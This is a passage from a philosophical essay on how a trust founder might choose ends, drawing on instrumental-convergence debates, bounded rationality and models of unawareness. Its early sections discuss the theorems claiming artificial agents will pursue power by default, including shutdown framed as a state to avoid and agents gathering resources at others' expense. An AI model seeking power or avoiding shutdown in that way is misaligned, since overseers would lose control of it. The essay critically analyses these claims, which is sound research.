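Even if capability would help with most ends, acquiring it may not be worth the effort. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow observes that a billion dollars might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk if it stopped to develop better technology.

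Gallow thinks some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends without drawbacks, it is useful, but so are birthday candles that have no drawbacks. If power means having more options, it is not certain to be useful, because choosing among more options takes more thought and people with fewer options may become resentful.

He also asked what follows if we know nothing about an agent's ends. He imagined a superintelligent agent that assigns a number to every complete way the world might be, based on its desires. These numbers are random and independent, with the same expected value and a symmetrical spread. In any one-off decision, such an agent is as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse.

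With three or more acts, one of them can be more likely than the others to come out best. Gallow showed that, if the random numbers follow a normal distribution, an agent is more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. The spread of our estimate of an act's expected utility is proportional to

√(Σ P(W)²),

where P(W) is the probability that the act leads to world W. This equals 1 for an act with a certain outcome and about 0.71 for one with two equally likely outcomes. An act with a wider spread is more likely to be the best of the three, and also more likely to be the worst.

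In decisions with several stages, Gallow also found a bias towards keeping one's present desires and another towards acts that leave more choices for later. He found none towards survival, technology or resources as such. The founder can cite the second bias as support, but it is small and doesn't specifically favour what she would normally call capability.

The result about one-off decisions is more awkward for her. If she knew nothing about which ends were worthwhile, she would have to think that her last £10,000 was as likely to do good dropped in the sea as spent on a fish ladder. Hardly anyone believes this, because people think a salmon's journey upstream is more likely to matter than the position of some coins. The second premise is plausible largely for the same reason. But the founder is then relying on her own view of which ends are likely to be worthwhile, which the argument was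 meant to make unnecessary.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents have several ends at once. Money would help with many of his ends, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to cause a catastrophe. He argues that the theorems don't establish the third.

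One of his objections is to how the theorems count outcomes. Suppose we replace the single state in which an agent is shut down with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave. It can move around inside Dreamland, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements favour going there. A sophisticated agent might reply that all those states are much the same, but then it doesn't mean much that shutdown is a single state either.

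The trustees' choice about the museum shows the same weakness. If the museum could be any of four colours and we list each colour as a separate outcome, the money has six possible uses, four of which are museums. A museum is then the best use in two-thirds of the rearrangements, so giving the money away at once ranks above waiting. The keeper who divided the sea into five coves changed the octopus's score in the same way.

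Thorstad also argues that we can't learn much about what an agent is likely to want by rearranging its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think those values could easily have been swapped. He likewise expects training to make an intelligent machine much more likely to have some goals than others.

That objection has less force against the founder than against someone predicting what a machine will do. She is planning under her own ignorance, and treating all rearrangements alike is a natural way to represent having no information. Turner and colleagues similarly argue that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power under their conditions. But Dreamland is a problem for her too, because she has to decide how to divide up the outcomes before she can rearrange them.

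### Recent attempts to settle the dispute

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least an element of truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks the claim may have limited value for prediction. We can't always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals. The claim becomes more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

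The founder's example helps explain both findings. The set {a, b} is at least as good as {a} whatever her tastes, because it contains {a}. But whether {a, c} is better than {b, c} depends on how likely she is to care about wild things. Near-absolute power is easier to rank, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome would have almost every other agent's options as well as its own. A trust for fish ladders and schools would have far less power than that.

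The word "helps" needs explaining as well. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that anyone who claims that some means promote nearly any goal must explain what it means to promote a goal. A natural suggestion is that it means raising the chance of achieving the goal, but whether a means does that depends on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose a disease has a 1% chance of being cured if the trustees do nothing, 2% if they endow a university and 5% if they pay for research on the disease. Endowing the university promotes the cure compared with doing nothing, but sets it back compared with paying for the research.

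Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think the exact strength of these arguments is still under investigation. They compare artificial agents to states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy every competitor, perhaps because states value the welfare of people elsewhere at least modestly. Here too, how far an agent goes to acquire a means depends on what else it cares about.

### A means held in reserve

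Suppose both premises are true and expanding capability requires giving up little. The founder then has a reason to build up capability, but only as a means. While she doesn't know which of her two tastes she will have, having the school as well as the marsh raises the value of her options from 5 to 10, so she should be willing to give up as much as 5 to keep the school. Once she learns that she cares about wild things, the marsh alone is worth 10 and the school adds nothing. If capability were her final end, she would still have a reason to keep the school.

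The reserve also has no value unless she learns something before choosing. If she had to choose between the marsh and the school while still ignorant, either would be worth 5 on average, so having both options would be no better than having one. Not knowing the ends is therefore at least as good a reason to learn about them as to expand capability. And, as with the spending date, the trustees have to draw on the reserve at some point.

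The argument also concerns the options of whoever will act, whereas the founder's clause concerns the capability of living things in general. Suppose she gives a neighbour the power to choose between the marsh and the school, and he follows his own taste. If his taste matches hers with probability *p*, the arrangement is worth 10*p* to her. It is worth 10 if they are certain to agree, 5 if they are as likely to agree as not, and nothing if they are certain to disagree. A value of 5 is no better than building the marsh now.

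Other agents can also remove options she already has. A company that learns to drain marshes cheaply has gained capability, but if wild things turn out to matter most, it may already have destroyed the best option on her list. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that power-seeking agents will often accumulate resources at others' expense.

Gallow, however, sees no reason to assume that one agent's power must come at the expense of another's, at least when power means the ability to pursue one's own ends. For example, a village that learns to keep accounts may one day run the founder's marsh better than her trustees could. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argues that an agent that disempowered humans might lose options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

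The founder might reply that she could come to care about other creatures getting what they want for themselves, and then their capability would matter even when they used it against her other aims. That is a reasonable end, but only one candidate. While she doesn't know what is worth pursuing, she has to weigh it against the possibility that some of those creatures will use their new abilities to destroy what turns out to matter. Until she knows more, she has a better reason to teach the villagers bookkeeping than to help the tapeworm find new hosts.

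## How a reasoner with limited time and thought can choose ends

If the founder doesn't know what is worth pursuing, she has a reason to find out before she signs the deed. But finding out takes time and thought, and she has only one winter, so she needs a way of choosing an end that somebody in her position could use.

### Looking until something is good enough

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* describes a method for people who can't compare everything. A person divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones instead of giving each an exact value. The dividing line is her *aspiration level*, which for somebody selling a house might be a price of $15,000. She then examines her options one at a time and takes the first that is sure to lead to a satisfactory outcome.

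Looking only for clearly won positions can greatly reduce the work of choosing a chess move. Eight moves by each player allow roughly 10²⁴ legal continuations, but in two middle-game positions that Simon tried, a player who searched this way could manage by examining fewer than 100.

Simon thought a person's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Someone who finds nothing satisfactory can also look for options she hadn't considered. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one choice could bring either a very large profit or ruin. They were extremely reluctant to keep to the choices he allowed and tried to invent safer ones. A founder who can't find a worthy purpose can likewise lower her standards or look for other purposes, for example by reading another book.

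### A search with numbers

Suppose the values of possible goals are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and examining a goal costs 0.01 in the same units. If the founder examines *n* goals and adopts the best, she can expect it to be worth *n*/(*n* + 1). After paying for the search, she has

*n*/(*n* + 1) − 0.01*n*.

| Goals examined | Expected value of the best | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
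| 4 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 0.08 | 0.809 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.10 | 0.809 |
| 20 | 0.952 | 0.20 | 0.752 |

She should examine nine, because examining a tenth would raise the expected value of the best by only about 0.009, which is less than the value she would lose by examining it.

She can do better still if she doesn't fix the number of goals to examine beforehand. When the best goal so far is worth *z*, examining another brings an expected gain of (1 − *z*)²/2. When *z* is about 0.86, this gain equals the 0.01 she gives up to examine the goal. So, if her list is long enough, the best possible policy is to satisfice with an aspiration level of about 0.86, stopping at the first goal worth at least that much. On average she will examine about seven goals and have 0.86 left after subtracting 0.01 for each, compared with 0.81 under the fixed plan.

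Simon derived a rule that a house seller should each day accept any offer at least as good as what he can expect to get by waiting. The seller's aspiration level therefore equals that expected result.

### What the calculation takes for granted

Simon pointed out that to work out this price, a seller needs virtually complete information about the chances of future offers. A seller without that information will start with a high price, watch what people offer, and adjust. The founder would need similar information about goals, but she has seen far fewer goals than a house seller sees prices.

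The reasoner has to know the range of values to set the right aspiration level. Suppose she assumes that values run from 0 to 1 and accepts any goal above 0.86, but they actually run from 0 to 10. She will adopt the first goal she examines 91% of the time, and end up with a goal worth about 5.4 on average. With the right aspiration level, she could expect about 9.6 after subtracting for the effort of searching. If she found a goal worth 5, she would learn that the scale goes above 1, but not how far above.

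She also needs reliable scores. Suppose half of her scores are accurate and half are random numbers between 0 and 1, and she can't tell which are which. The highest-scoring of nine goals will still score 0.9 on average, but its average value will be only 0.7. She should then examine six goals instead of nine, for a net value of about 0.62. If all her scores are random, she should pick a goal without examining any.

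A founder's list of possible goals also has to include the good ones. If she considers only purposes that other founders have endowed, she won't find a new one, however long she searches. She may also be unable to appreciate some values without experiences she hasn't had.

Even a complete list with accurate scores does not settle what the scores should measure. The house seller compares offers in dollars because he wants money. If the founder scores goals by how much happiness they would produce, she has already adopted happiness as her end and is comparing means to it. The calculation can help her decide how long to look for an end only if she already has a way to tell good ends from bad ones.

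### Whether limited thought affects only means

In 1955 Simon included a person's preferences among the "givens" of a rational choice, the things that calculation starts from. He returned to the limits of reason in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983). In published notes on the book, Smus quotes its claim that reason is "wholly instrumental", meaning that it can at best show us how to reach a destination, not which one to choose.

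This is close to Russell's view, and it suggests that bounded rationality limits only the choice of means. For example, the founder might build the wrong fish ladder because she lacks time.

But limited thought can affect which ends people choose, even if reason never supplies an end. People can adopt only ends that occur to them. They can also mistake a means for a final end. The founder might write "more life" in her deed when another week's thought would have shown her that she wanted life only for the experiences some creatures have. Or she might want both more life and less suffering and fail to notice that the two often conflict. With more time, she could correct both mistakes by working out what she already cared about. Simon's view allows for this, so bounded rationality limits the choice of ends as well as means. A harder problem is whether reason could help someone who had no ends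 to begin with, or only bad ones.

### Deciding how to decide

The founder's calculation also left out the time and thought that the calculation itself takes. Before working out how many goals to examine, she could ask whether working that out is worth the time. She could then ask whether that question is worth the time, and so on without end. If she must always settle the prior question first, she never gets to the goals.

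Economists have the same difficulty when they explain imperfect choices by the time and effort that thinking takes. They often assume that a person chooses the best method of deciding, taking that time and effort into account. But if choosing the best action is too hard for her, choosing the best method may be too hard as well, and so may choosing how to choose a method. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, tried to show that this regress doesn't make such theories inconsistent.

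In one of Lipman's examples, a man can take $100 or gamble on a 500-digit number. The gamble pays nothing if the number is prime and $200 otherwise. Like the person in Savage's example who bets on a digit of π, he has all the information he needs but doesn't know the answer. Lipman represents this by letting him treat both answers as possible, although one is logically impossible. Trying to compute the answer is also one of the man's options. He may be unsure whether his calculator can handle the number, so he could buy a book of algorithms, but he may be unsure about the book too.

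Lipman looked for a set of options O that is complete, in the sense that

O = D(U(O)).

U(O) is the man's uncertainty about the options in O, and D lists everything he could do given that uncertainty, including every way to reduce it. We can start with his two basic actions, add ways of thinking about them, then ways of thinking about those, and so on. Each round gives a higher level of options.

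Going through all the finite levels isn't generally enough. Someone could follow a procedure that uses a computation from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on without end, and that procedure as a whole belongs to no finite level. Lipman proved that if the construction continues far enough beyond the finite levels, it stops adding anything new. To prove this, he had to limit how many aspects of a person's uncertainty a single computation can address, because otherwise there would always be more possible computations than the description of the person's uncertainty could cover.

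The decision-maker doesn't have to work through these levels. The theorist works through them to show that a complete description exists, then assumes that the decision-maker takes whichever option seems best to him. Lipman's result therefore shows that we can consistently describe the founder as having limited rationality and still choosing what seems best to her, including how long to think.

Lipman's theory doesn't help a founder decide how long to think. He proved that a complete description exists without showing how to construct one, and he took the person's perceptions as given, however inaccurate. A founder who thought a bamboo plantation was the best purpose in the world would still fit his theory. He also noted that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so no course of thought can remove all of a founder's doubt about whether that course was worthwhile.

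How a person perceives her options can depend on trivial things, such as their order. Lipman imagines someone with a list of 45,000 strategies, the first of which is worse than one of the others whatever happens. She will probably notice this if the better one is in row 2, but she may miss it if it is in row 20,000. The founder's choice might similarly depend on the order in which her solicitor lists the candidates.

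Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, doubts that people with limited minds face anything like Lipman's infinite hierarchy. The effort needed to solve each further problem rises quickly, and the benefit soon shrinks. The philosopher Jon Elster suggested stopping at some level and choosing an option that is good enough. Thorstad answers that people can also deliberate about what to count as good enough and where to look first, so Elster's suggestion doesn't end the regress by itself.

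His own solution is to judge each level separately. People probably face only the first few levels, because they can't make choices at the others. He also thinks a person can deliberate rationally and still act irrationally. In his example, a mother has to give all her attention to food, work and her children's education. She borrows too much, can't repay the loan, and her family loses its home. It was reasonable for her to focus on urgent problems, but not to take the loan.

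By this reasoning, the founder may be right to stop after two books and still choose a bad purpose. Judging her this way seems fair, but it requires a standard for choosing purposes as well as one for deciding how much to read. Thorstad's standard is that the rational choice is the one with the most value. This doesn't settle which things have value, and no option meets it when every option is worse than some other, as with the date for spending the fund.

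### Ends that a person achieves by finding other ends

Schmidtz accepts that reasoning connects means to ends, but argues that it can still lead us to final ends. In his example, Kate, a future surgeon, wants to settle on a career. He calls this a *maieutic end* (from the Greek for midwifery), an end that someone achieves by coming to have other ends.

Once Kate settles on surgery, she has achieved her earlier end of finding a career and stops pursuing it. If she had wanted to be a surgeon only for the prestige, she would lose her reason to continue when she stopped caring about prestige. But because she practises surgery for its own sake, her reason to continue doesn't depend on that earlier end.

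Kate presumably had a reason to want a career. Schmidtz suggests that people have a general maieutic end of finding something to live for. Finding it helps them survive, because a person with nothing to live for may lose the will to live. Survival lets them pursue the ends they have found. The reasoning is circular, but each step is a claim about human psychology that could be false. Schmidtz compares the bare survival instinct to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind.

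The main objection is that almost any absorbing end, even ruining a rival, could give a person plenty to live for. Schmidtz can reply that some ends do this better than others. A good end suits a person's abilities and is demanding without being overwhelming. It also leaves her able to pursue and care about other things, which is why he thinks a life of intoxication is a poor choice. But a talented and energetic tyrant's end could meet all these conditions. Schmidtz says he is defending the rationality of choosing an end, not of the end itself. That is a fair answer to Russell, but the founder also wants to know whether her purpose is a good one.

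His account does suit someone with little time. If Kate can't rank her possible careers, she may eventually do best to pick one and hope to grow into it. Someone who needs a car likewise picks one even when none on sale is clearly the best. It can be reasonable to stop comparing options once further delay would do too much harm, even if none has proved best.

### Making ends fit together

In a 1994 book about final ends, the philosopher Henry Richardson argued that people can also reason about ends by revising them until they support one another. Often this means making a vague end more specific. If the founder wants more life and less suffering, she could change the first end to "more life of kinds that can fare well". She then needs to check whether the new wording still expresses what she cared about and fits her other ends, but she doesn't need a scale for weighing life against suffering.

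However, ends can fit together and still be bad. A miser who cares only about money, and values his health and friends only as ways of getting it, may have no conflicts to resolve. Richardson's defenders can reply that people can also test their ends against their convictions about particular cases. If the founder is sure that breeding cleverer rats that suffer more would not be an improvement, she has a reason to revise a purpose by which it would count as one. The miser may have no such conviction, and then this method gives him no reason to change.

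The method can also take more thought than anybody has. Twenty ends make 190 pairs, and three or more ends may conflict even when no two of them do. There are over a million possible combinations. The founder can deal with conflicts as they come up, but some will probably come up only after she has died.

### Acting before having reasons

In a 1971 essay, the organisation theorist James March objected to the idea that people should always have goals first and then act consistently with them, because he thought it left too little room for finding better goals. He proposed a "technology of foolishness", in which people treat their goals as hypotheses and sometimes act before they have good reasons. The founder could run a small school for two years without having decided that she cares about learning. Simon had similarly observed in 1955 that a creature doesn't know how well it likes cheese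 until it has eaten some.

But testing a goal this way may change the person who judges the result. Schmidtz describes a chess grandmaster who finds chess supremely important partly because he is losing his capacity to find anything else important. The grandmaster would call his experiment with chess a great success. If the founder spends two years among teachers, she may come to judge everything by what it does for schools.

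March saw foolishness as a kind of play, a temporary break from the usual rules, after which critical judgement returns. That helps if the trial is short and the founder can undo it. Some of her reactions, such as boredom, also don't depend on having already accepted the goal, and she can ask a friend who took no part. A trial that is hard to undo, such as draining a marsh to see whether she minds, would be much harder to defend.

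### Why people keep the goals they have chosen

How long a trial can safely last depends partly on how quickly people become attached to a goal. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, by Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, reviews evidence that people can become attached to a goal as soon as they choose it. A familiar explanation is *sunk cost*, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it.

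The strongest evidence that sunk costs aren't the whole explanation comes from an experiment by Chu and Schulz. Adults and children chose between two goals that they would later have to pursue, and learned what each goal would require either before or after choosing. When they learned this afterward, they strongly tended to keep the goal they had chosen, although they had put nothing into it yet. The options were the same in both cases, so the difference came from having made a choice.

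In an experiment by Holton and colleagues, people worked towards a chosen goal while receiving information about its value and the value of the alternatives. As they progressed, they increasingly ignored information about the alternatives, even though switching was sometimes worthwhile. They still responded when their own goal lost value. More committed people were also worse at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives. This correlation doesn't show whether commitment narrowed their attention or narrower attention made them more committed.

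Holton and colleagues propose that stubbornness is often useful. Somebody who has decided to make lasagne can stop thinking about other recipes and is less likely to give in to the takeaway next door. A goal can also motivate people when there is no immediate reward. In an example they take from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, people start a game for exercise or company but want to win once it is under way. This is much like Schmidtz's distinction between the reasons for choosing an end and the reasons for pursuing it.

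These benefits are plausible, but the experiments are better evidence that people persist than that persistence helps them. Persistence usually lowers people's rewards in the laboratory, and the proposed benefits mostly concern life outside it. The laboratory tasks are also much shorter and simpler than running a trust.

In another study in the review, participants tended to choose goals by habit, based on what had brought rewards before, and reserved careful planning for how to reach them. This saves effort and may be sensible for an everyday goal like dinner. It would be a poor way to write a permanent deed, because the founder would give the least thought to the goal, which her trustees can't change.

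She can guard against some of this by finding out what a purpose would cost before she chooses it. Her trustees may notice when their own projects fail but overlook a better purpose, so she could also have an outsider compare purposes every twenty years. An outsider who hadn't chosen the existing purpose would have less reason to be attached to it.

### Whether "expand capability" is a maieutic end

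If the founder can't choose a final end with confidence, she might hope her trustees will discover one by expanding capability. Her clause would then work the way Kate's wish for a career did.

The clause, as written, does not set a maieutic end, which a person achieves by coming to have another end. Kate achieved hers by coming to want something else, but trustees who build a fish ladder can make salmon more capable without acquiring a new end. Even if they came to love the river for its own sake, they would not have finished with the clause, because it always calls for more capability, whereas a maieutic end such as settling on a career drops away once somebody achieves it.

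The general end of finding something to live for is closer to the founder's clause, because people can achieve it to a greater or lesser degree. The founder's clause can never be fully satisfied, but Schmidtz thinks this end can be. In his view, someone with enough to live for should turn down another project, however attractive, because it would take time and energy from the projects they already have.

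Capability can still help someone achieve a maieutic end. Kate has to be able to study and to imagine different careers before she can settle on one. The trustees might learn some ecology, or spend a year with people who live differently, to find a purpose worth adopting. They would then have a reason to develop the abilities that help people choose ends, but not a reason to develop capability in general.

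The founder could write a deed with a maieutic end: "Spend ten years finding a purpose to which you can devote yourselves, and then pursue it." This might partly answer Turgot's complaint that founders can't pass on their zeal. Schmidtz thinks people grow into ends they choose for themselves more readily than into ends others choose for them.

If the founder lets the first trustees choose a permanent purpose for the land, they might choose to build a golf course, and later boards would have to live with a purpose they hadn't chosen. If each board could choose again, one might spend thirty years restoring a marsh and the next might sell it. The founder could allow only purposes that leave living things more capable, but the trustees would still have to decide whether a golf course's benefit to golfers outweighed its harm to frogs.

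## Possibilities and values nobody has yet conceived

Trustees who weigh a golf course against frogs know what both are, but over four centuries the most important effects of their choice may be ones that nobody on the first board had thought of.

Being unaware of a possibility is different from being uncertain about it. The founder is uncertain whether the river will flood next winter, because she can picture a flood and estimate how likely it is. She has no view about the likelihood of a possibility that has never occurred to her. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, give the example of the people who built Iceland's first hydropower plant in 1904, when some thought importing coal was a viable alternative. Scientists had already discovered that human activity could warm the climate, but few people knew this until the 1970s, and it played no part in the decision. The builders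 arguably made the right choice without knowing one of the best reasons for it.

Steele and Stefánsson also include possibilities that people overlook through absent-mindedness. A good adviser can remind the founder of those, but can't tell her about something nobody alive has thought of.

### Why the usual model of knowledge leaves no room for unawareness

Economists usually represent what a person knows with a set of states, Ω. Each state completely describes one way the world might be, and an event is the set of states in which some statement is true. K(E) is the set of states in which the person knows that event E has happened. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) proves that such a model can't represent someone who is unaware of some things and knows others.

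The simplest version of the model wrongly implies that anyone who doesn't know something knows that she doesn't know it. Dekel and his co-authors describe a man who is having a house built and doesn't foresee that city regulations will forbid his driveway. He doesn't know about the regulations, but it would be absurd to say he knows that he doesn't. Other economists had therefore dropped this implication and hoped that the rest of the model would be adequate.

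Dekel and his co-authors tested that hope with three requirements, where U(E) is the set of states in which a person is unaware of E:

- If she is unaware of an event, she doesn't know that it has happened, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know.
- She never knows that she is unaware of a particular event.
- If she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose the founder has never thought of viruses, and E is the event that a virus has killed her frogs. By the third requirement, she is unaware of being unaware of E. By the first, she then doesn't know that she doesn't know she is unaware of E. But by the second, "she doesn't know she is unaware of E" is true in every state. The model treats all statements that are true in every state as the same event, Ω, so this one counts as the same as "it is raining or it isn't". In symbols,

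U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω).

So if the founder is unaware of anything, for example viruses, she can't know obvious truths such as that it is either raining or not raining.

Dekel and colleagues also proved a result that doesn't require people to know every obvious truth. It requires only that someone who is aware of a statement knows that it implies itself. Even then, anyone who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

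They traced the problem to two assumptions. One is that every state is a real possibility, in which each statement is either true or false. The other is that whether a person knows a statement depends only on the states in which it is true, which is why a remark about viruses could count as the same as a remark about rain. They suggested dropping the first assumption. The states in the founder's mind would then be less complete than an economist's, and statements about viruses would be neither true nor false in the founder's states. In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) developed a model in which several people can be unaware of different things. It replaces the single set of states with many separate sets, some of which describe the world in a richer vocabulary than others.

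Some writers think the standard model can be kept. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that the standard model may fail for only one of them. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, keeps the standard states and revises the requirement that people know every obvious truth. This dispute matters less to the founder than a point Dekel and his co-authors accept, which is that a person can know there is something she is unaware of. She can't know what it is, so she can plan for surprises only in general terms.

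### When a new possibility comes to mind

Suppose the founder's frogs are dying. She has thought of only two explanations, drought and herons, and gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Then a vet mentions a fungus she has never heard of. The usual rule for revising beliefs, *conditionalisation*, applies when someone learns that a possibility they had already considered is true, so it doesn't cover the fungus.

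Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed keeping the ratios between the old probabilities in such cases. If the founder gives the fungus 0.25, she has 0.75 left for the other two. Drought gets 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 and herons get 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, so drought is still one and a half times as likely as herons. The name fits because the rule is ordinary conditionalisation run backwards. If a test later rules out the fungus, conditionalisation returns drought to 0.45/0.75 = 0.6 and herons to 0.30/0.75 = 0.4.

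The rule gives no basis for assigning the fungus 0.25 rather than 0.05. It also assumes that hearing about the fungus gives her no reason to favour drought over herons or the reverse.

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson show that this assumption can fail. In one of their examples, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late. You become convinced that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then somebody points out that they may be planning your birthday party. This possibility, which had never occurred to you, makes friendship more likely relative to an affair.

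A new possibility can also upset old ratios when it only divides up the existing ones. In another of their examples, you know that tonight's film is either a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to you that its language may be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner prefers simple films, and you associate simple language with thrillers. Suppose you began by thinking the two genres equally likely. If you now give easy language a probability of 0.8, and think a thriller has a 0.7 chance if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is difficult, the probability of a thriller rises to

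0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

A defender of the rule can divide the change into two steps. You first become aware of the new possibility, keeping the old ratios, and then learn something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens between the steps that could count as learning. They allow that the rule may be right in narrower settings, such as Karni and Vierø's own, where the new possibilities exclude all the old ones.

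### Two cases with the same structure

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raises a harder problem with two examples. In the first, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room in his landlord's flat, and you hear singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, then realize there may be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to toss a fair coin. You assume the tails side shows a lion, then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead.

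The table gives the new possibility 0.2 in each case and fills in the other probabilities as Mahtani thinks a sensible person would.

| Who is singing | Before | After | How the coin lands | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A tenant | 0.5 | 0.6 | Tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 | Lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Another tenant | – | 0.2 | Stonehenge | – | 0.2 |

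Before the new possibility comes up, the probabilities in the two cases are the same. Afterwards, the landlord and Bob are still equally likely, but heads and the lion are not. If all the old ratios had to stay the same, "Bob" and "a tenant" would remain equally likely, leaving no probability for another tenant. Steele and Stefánsson had suggested keeping a ratio only when the new possibility is irrelevant to it. Mahtani shows that this rule gives a good answer in the shower case but requires heads and the lion to stay equally likely. Someone who learns about Stonehenge would then have to believe that a fair coin is more likely to land tails than heads.

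She concludes that the right answer depends on attitudes people already have towards things they haven't consciously considered. Meeting another tenant at Bob's home will only mildly surprise you if it looks like shared housing, but it will astonish you if it is a small flat where you have often stayed and nobody has mentioned another tenant. Your earlier attitude explains the difference, even though you had never thought about another tenant. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) instead thinks we need a theory of how a person's set of possibilities changes before we can say how her beliefs should extend to the new ones.

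Mahtani's explanation is convincing for tenants and coins, but she sets aside radically new concepts, which the founder most needs help with. The founder may be disposed to be surprised by a second tenant, but it is much less clear that she has any disposition towards a form of life that nobody could describe to her in words she understands.

Without a general rule, the trustees can't assume that their old comparisons will still hold after a discovery. For example, a board might think it slightly better to drain a bog and plant a wood than to leave the bog alone. A later board that knows about the greenhouse effect, and that peat stores carbon, may reverse the ranking even though neither option is new.

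### What "something else" could be worth

The founder could prepare for surprises by reserving some probability for "something else", which philosophers call a *catch-all*. If she had given it 0.25 before the vet came, she could have taken the probability for the fungus from that 0.25.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can grasp a catch-all that covers every possibility she has missed. To understand "all the others", she would need some idea of the complete set, including the possibilities she doesn't know, and by assumption she can't describe all of that set. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, rejects the argument that catch-alls are defective and thinks people become more aware by learning to distinguish possibilities within what they already had. In their book, Steele and Stefánsson accept a more modest catch-all that stands for whatever the person suspects she has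 left out. This seems enough for the founder, who can suspect that her list is incomplete without any idea of a complete one.

A decision-maker who uses a catch-all also has to give it a value. Karni and Vierø (2016) showed how to assign a utility to consequences that a person can't imagine and that may not exist. Steele and Stefánsson apply the same idea to a policy-maker who is considering solar radiation management, a technique that could reduce climate change. She might prefer to use it under every contingency she can list and still decide against it, because she fears contingencies she can't list.

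Suppose the listed contingencies have a total probability of 0.9, and under them the technique is better than doing nothing by 10 units on average. The catch-all has a probability of 0.1, and the technique's advantage under it is *v*. The overall advantage is then

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × *v* = 9 + 0.1*v*,

which is positive only if *v* is greater than −90. If she decides against the technique, we can infer that she puts *v* at −90 or lower. This shows that her caution is consistent with maximising expected utility. But the value of the catch-all comes from her decision, so it can't also tell her what to decide.

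She might get some guidance from past surprises. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin base the probability of a catch-all on how often a person has failed to foresee things. In the 1920s, Australians released a moth that successfully controlled prickly pear, an invasive cactus, but some other imported species did great harm. Somebody planning another release could check how often earlier ones had unforeseen effects and how bad those effects were. The founder has no similar record of trusts that spent four centuries making living things more capable.

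Even a good record would cover only some kinds of surprise. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people go to film festivals partly to discover genres they have never heard of, and can still compare going with staying at home. But Steele and Stefánsson take a person's ends as given. The founder can estimate the value of an unknown film because she has some idea of what she wants from films. If the unknown thing is a new kind of value, she can learn little from past surprises about how much it is worth, because she judged them by the values she already had.

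### Experiences that change the person who judges them

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people face a version of this problem in their own lives. She imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say it is wonderful, but they also say that you can't understand what it's like until you are one. Having a first child is her main example from real life. Each is *epistemically transformative*, because it teaches you something that you couldn't have learned without it, and *personally transformative*, because it changes what you care about most. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

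1. To choose rationally by the usual standard, you must be able to assign a value to the outcome of each option.
2. When you choose on the basis of what your life would be like, the value of an outcome depends on what it would be like for you.
3. If an experience is epistemically transformative, you can't know what it would be like until you have had it.
4. So you can't assign a value to that outcome beforehand.
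5. If the experience is also personally transformative, it may change your preferences, and the usual standard doesn't tell you whether to use your present preferences or your later ones.
6. So you can't make this choice rationally by the usual standard on the basis of what your life would be like.

The step from 3 to 4 is the weakest. Steele and Stefánsson briefly object that someone can estimate an experience's value without fully knowing what it is like. For example, people who have never been burned alive know that it is worth avoiding. Other people's reports can also help, but Paul's vampire example shows their limits. The vampires all recommend being a vampire, but they now have the tastes of vampires.

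Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience to find out what it is like and who they will become. This gives an explorer a reason to go that doesn't depend on knowing what she will find. But it applies equally to a wonderful new life and to a life of delusion that she would later defend just as warmly, so she needs another reason to prefer one to the other.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

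The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied to Paul at length in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). Against premise 4, he argues that a person can treat the value of an outcome as one more thing she is uncertain about. She doesn't need to know how much she will enjoy being a parent, so long as she can give probabilities to several possible answers. To deal with changing preferences, he proposes that she combine the values of her past, present and future selves in a weighted sum:

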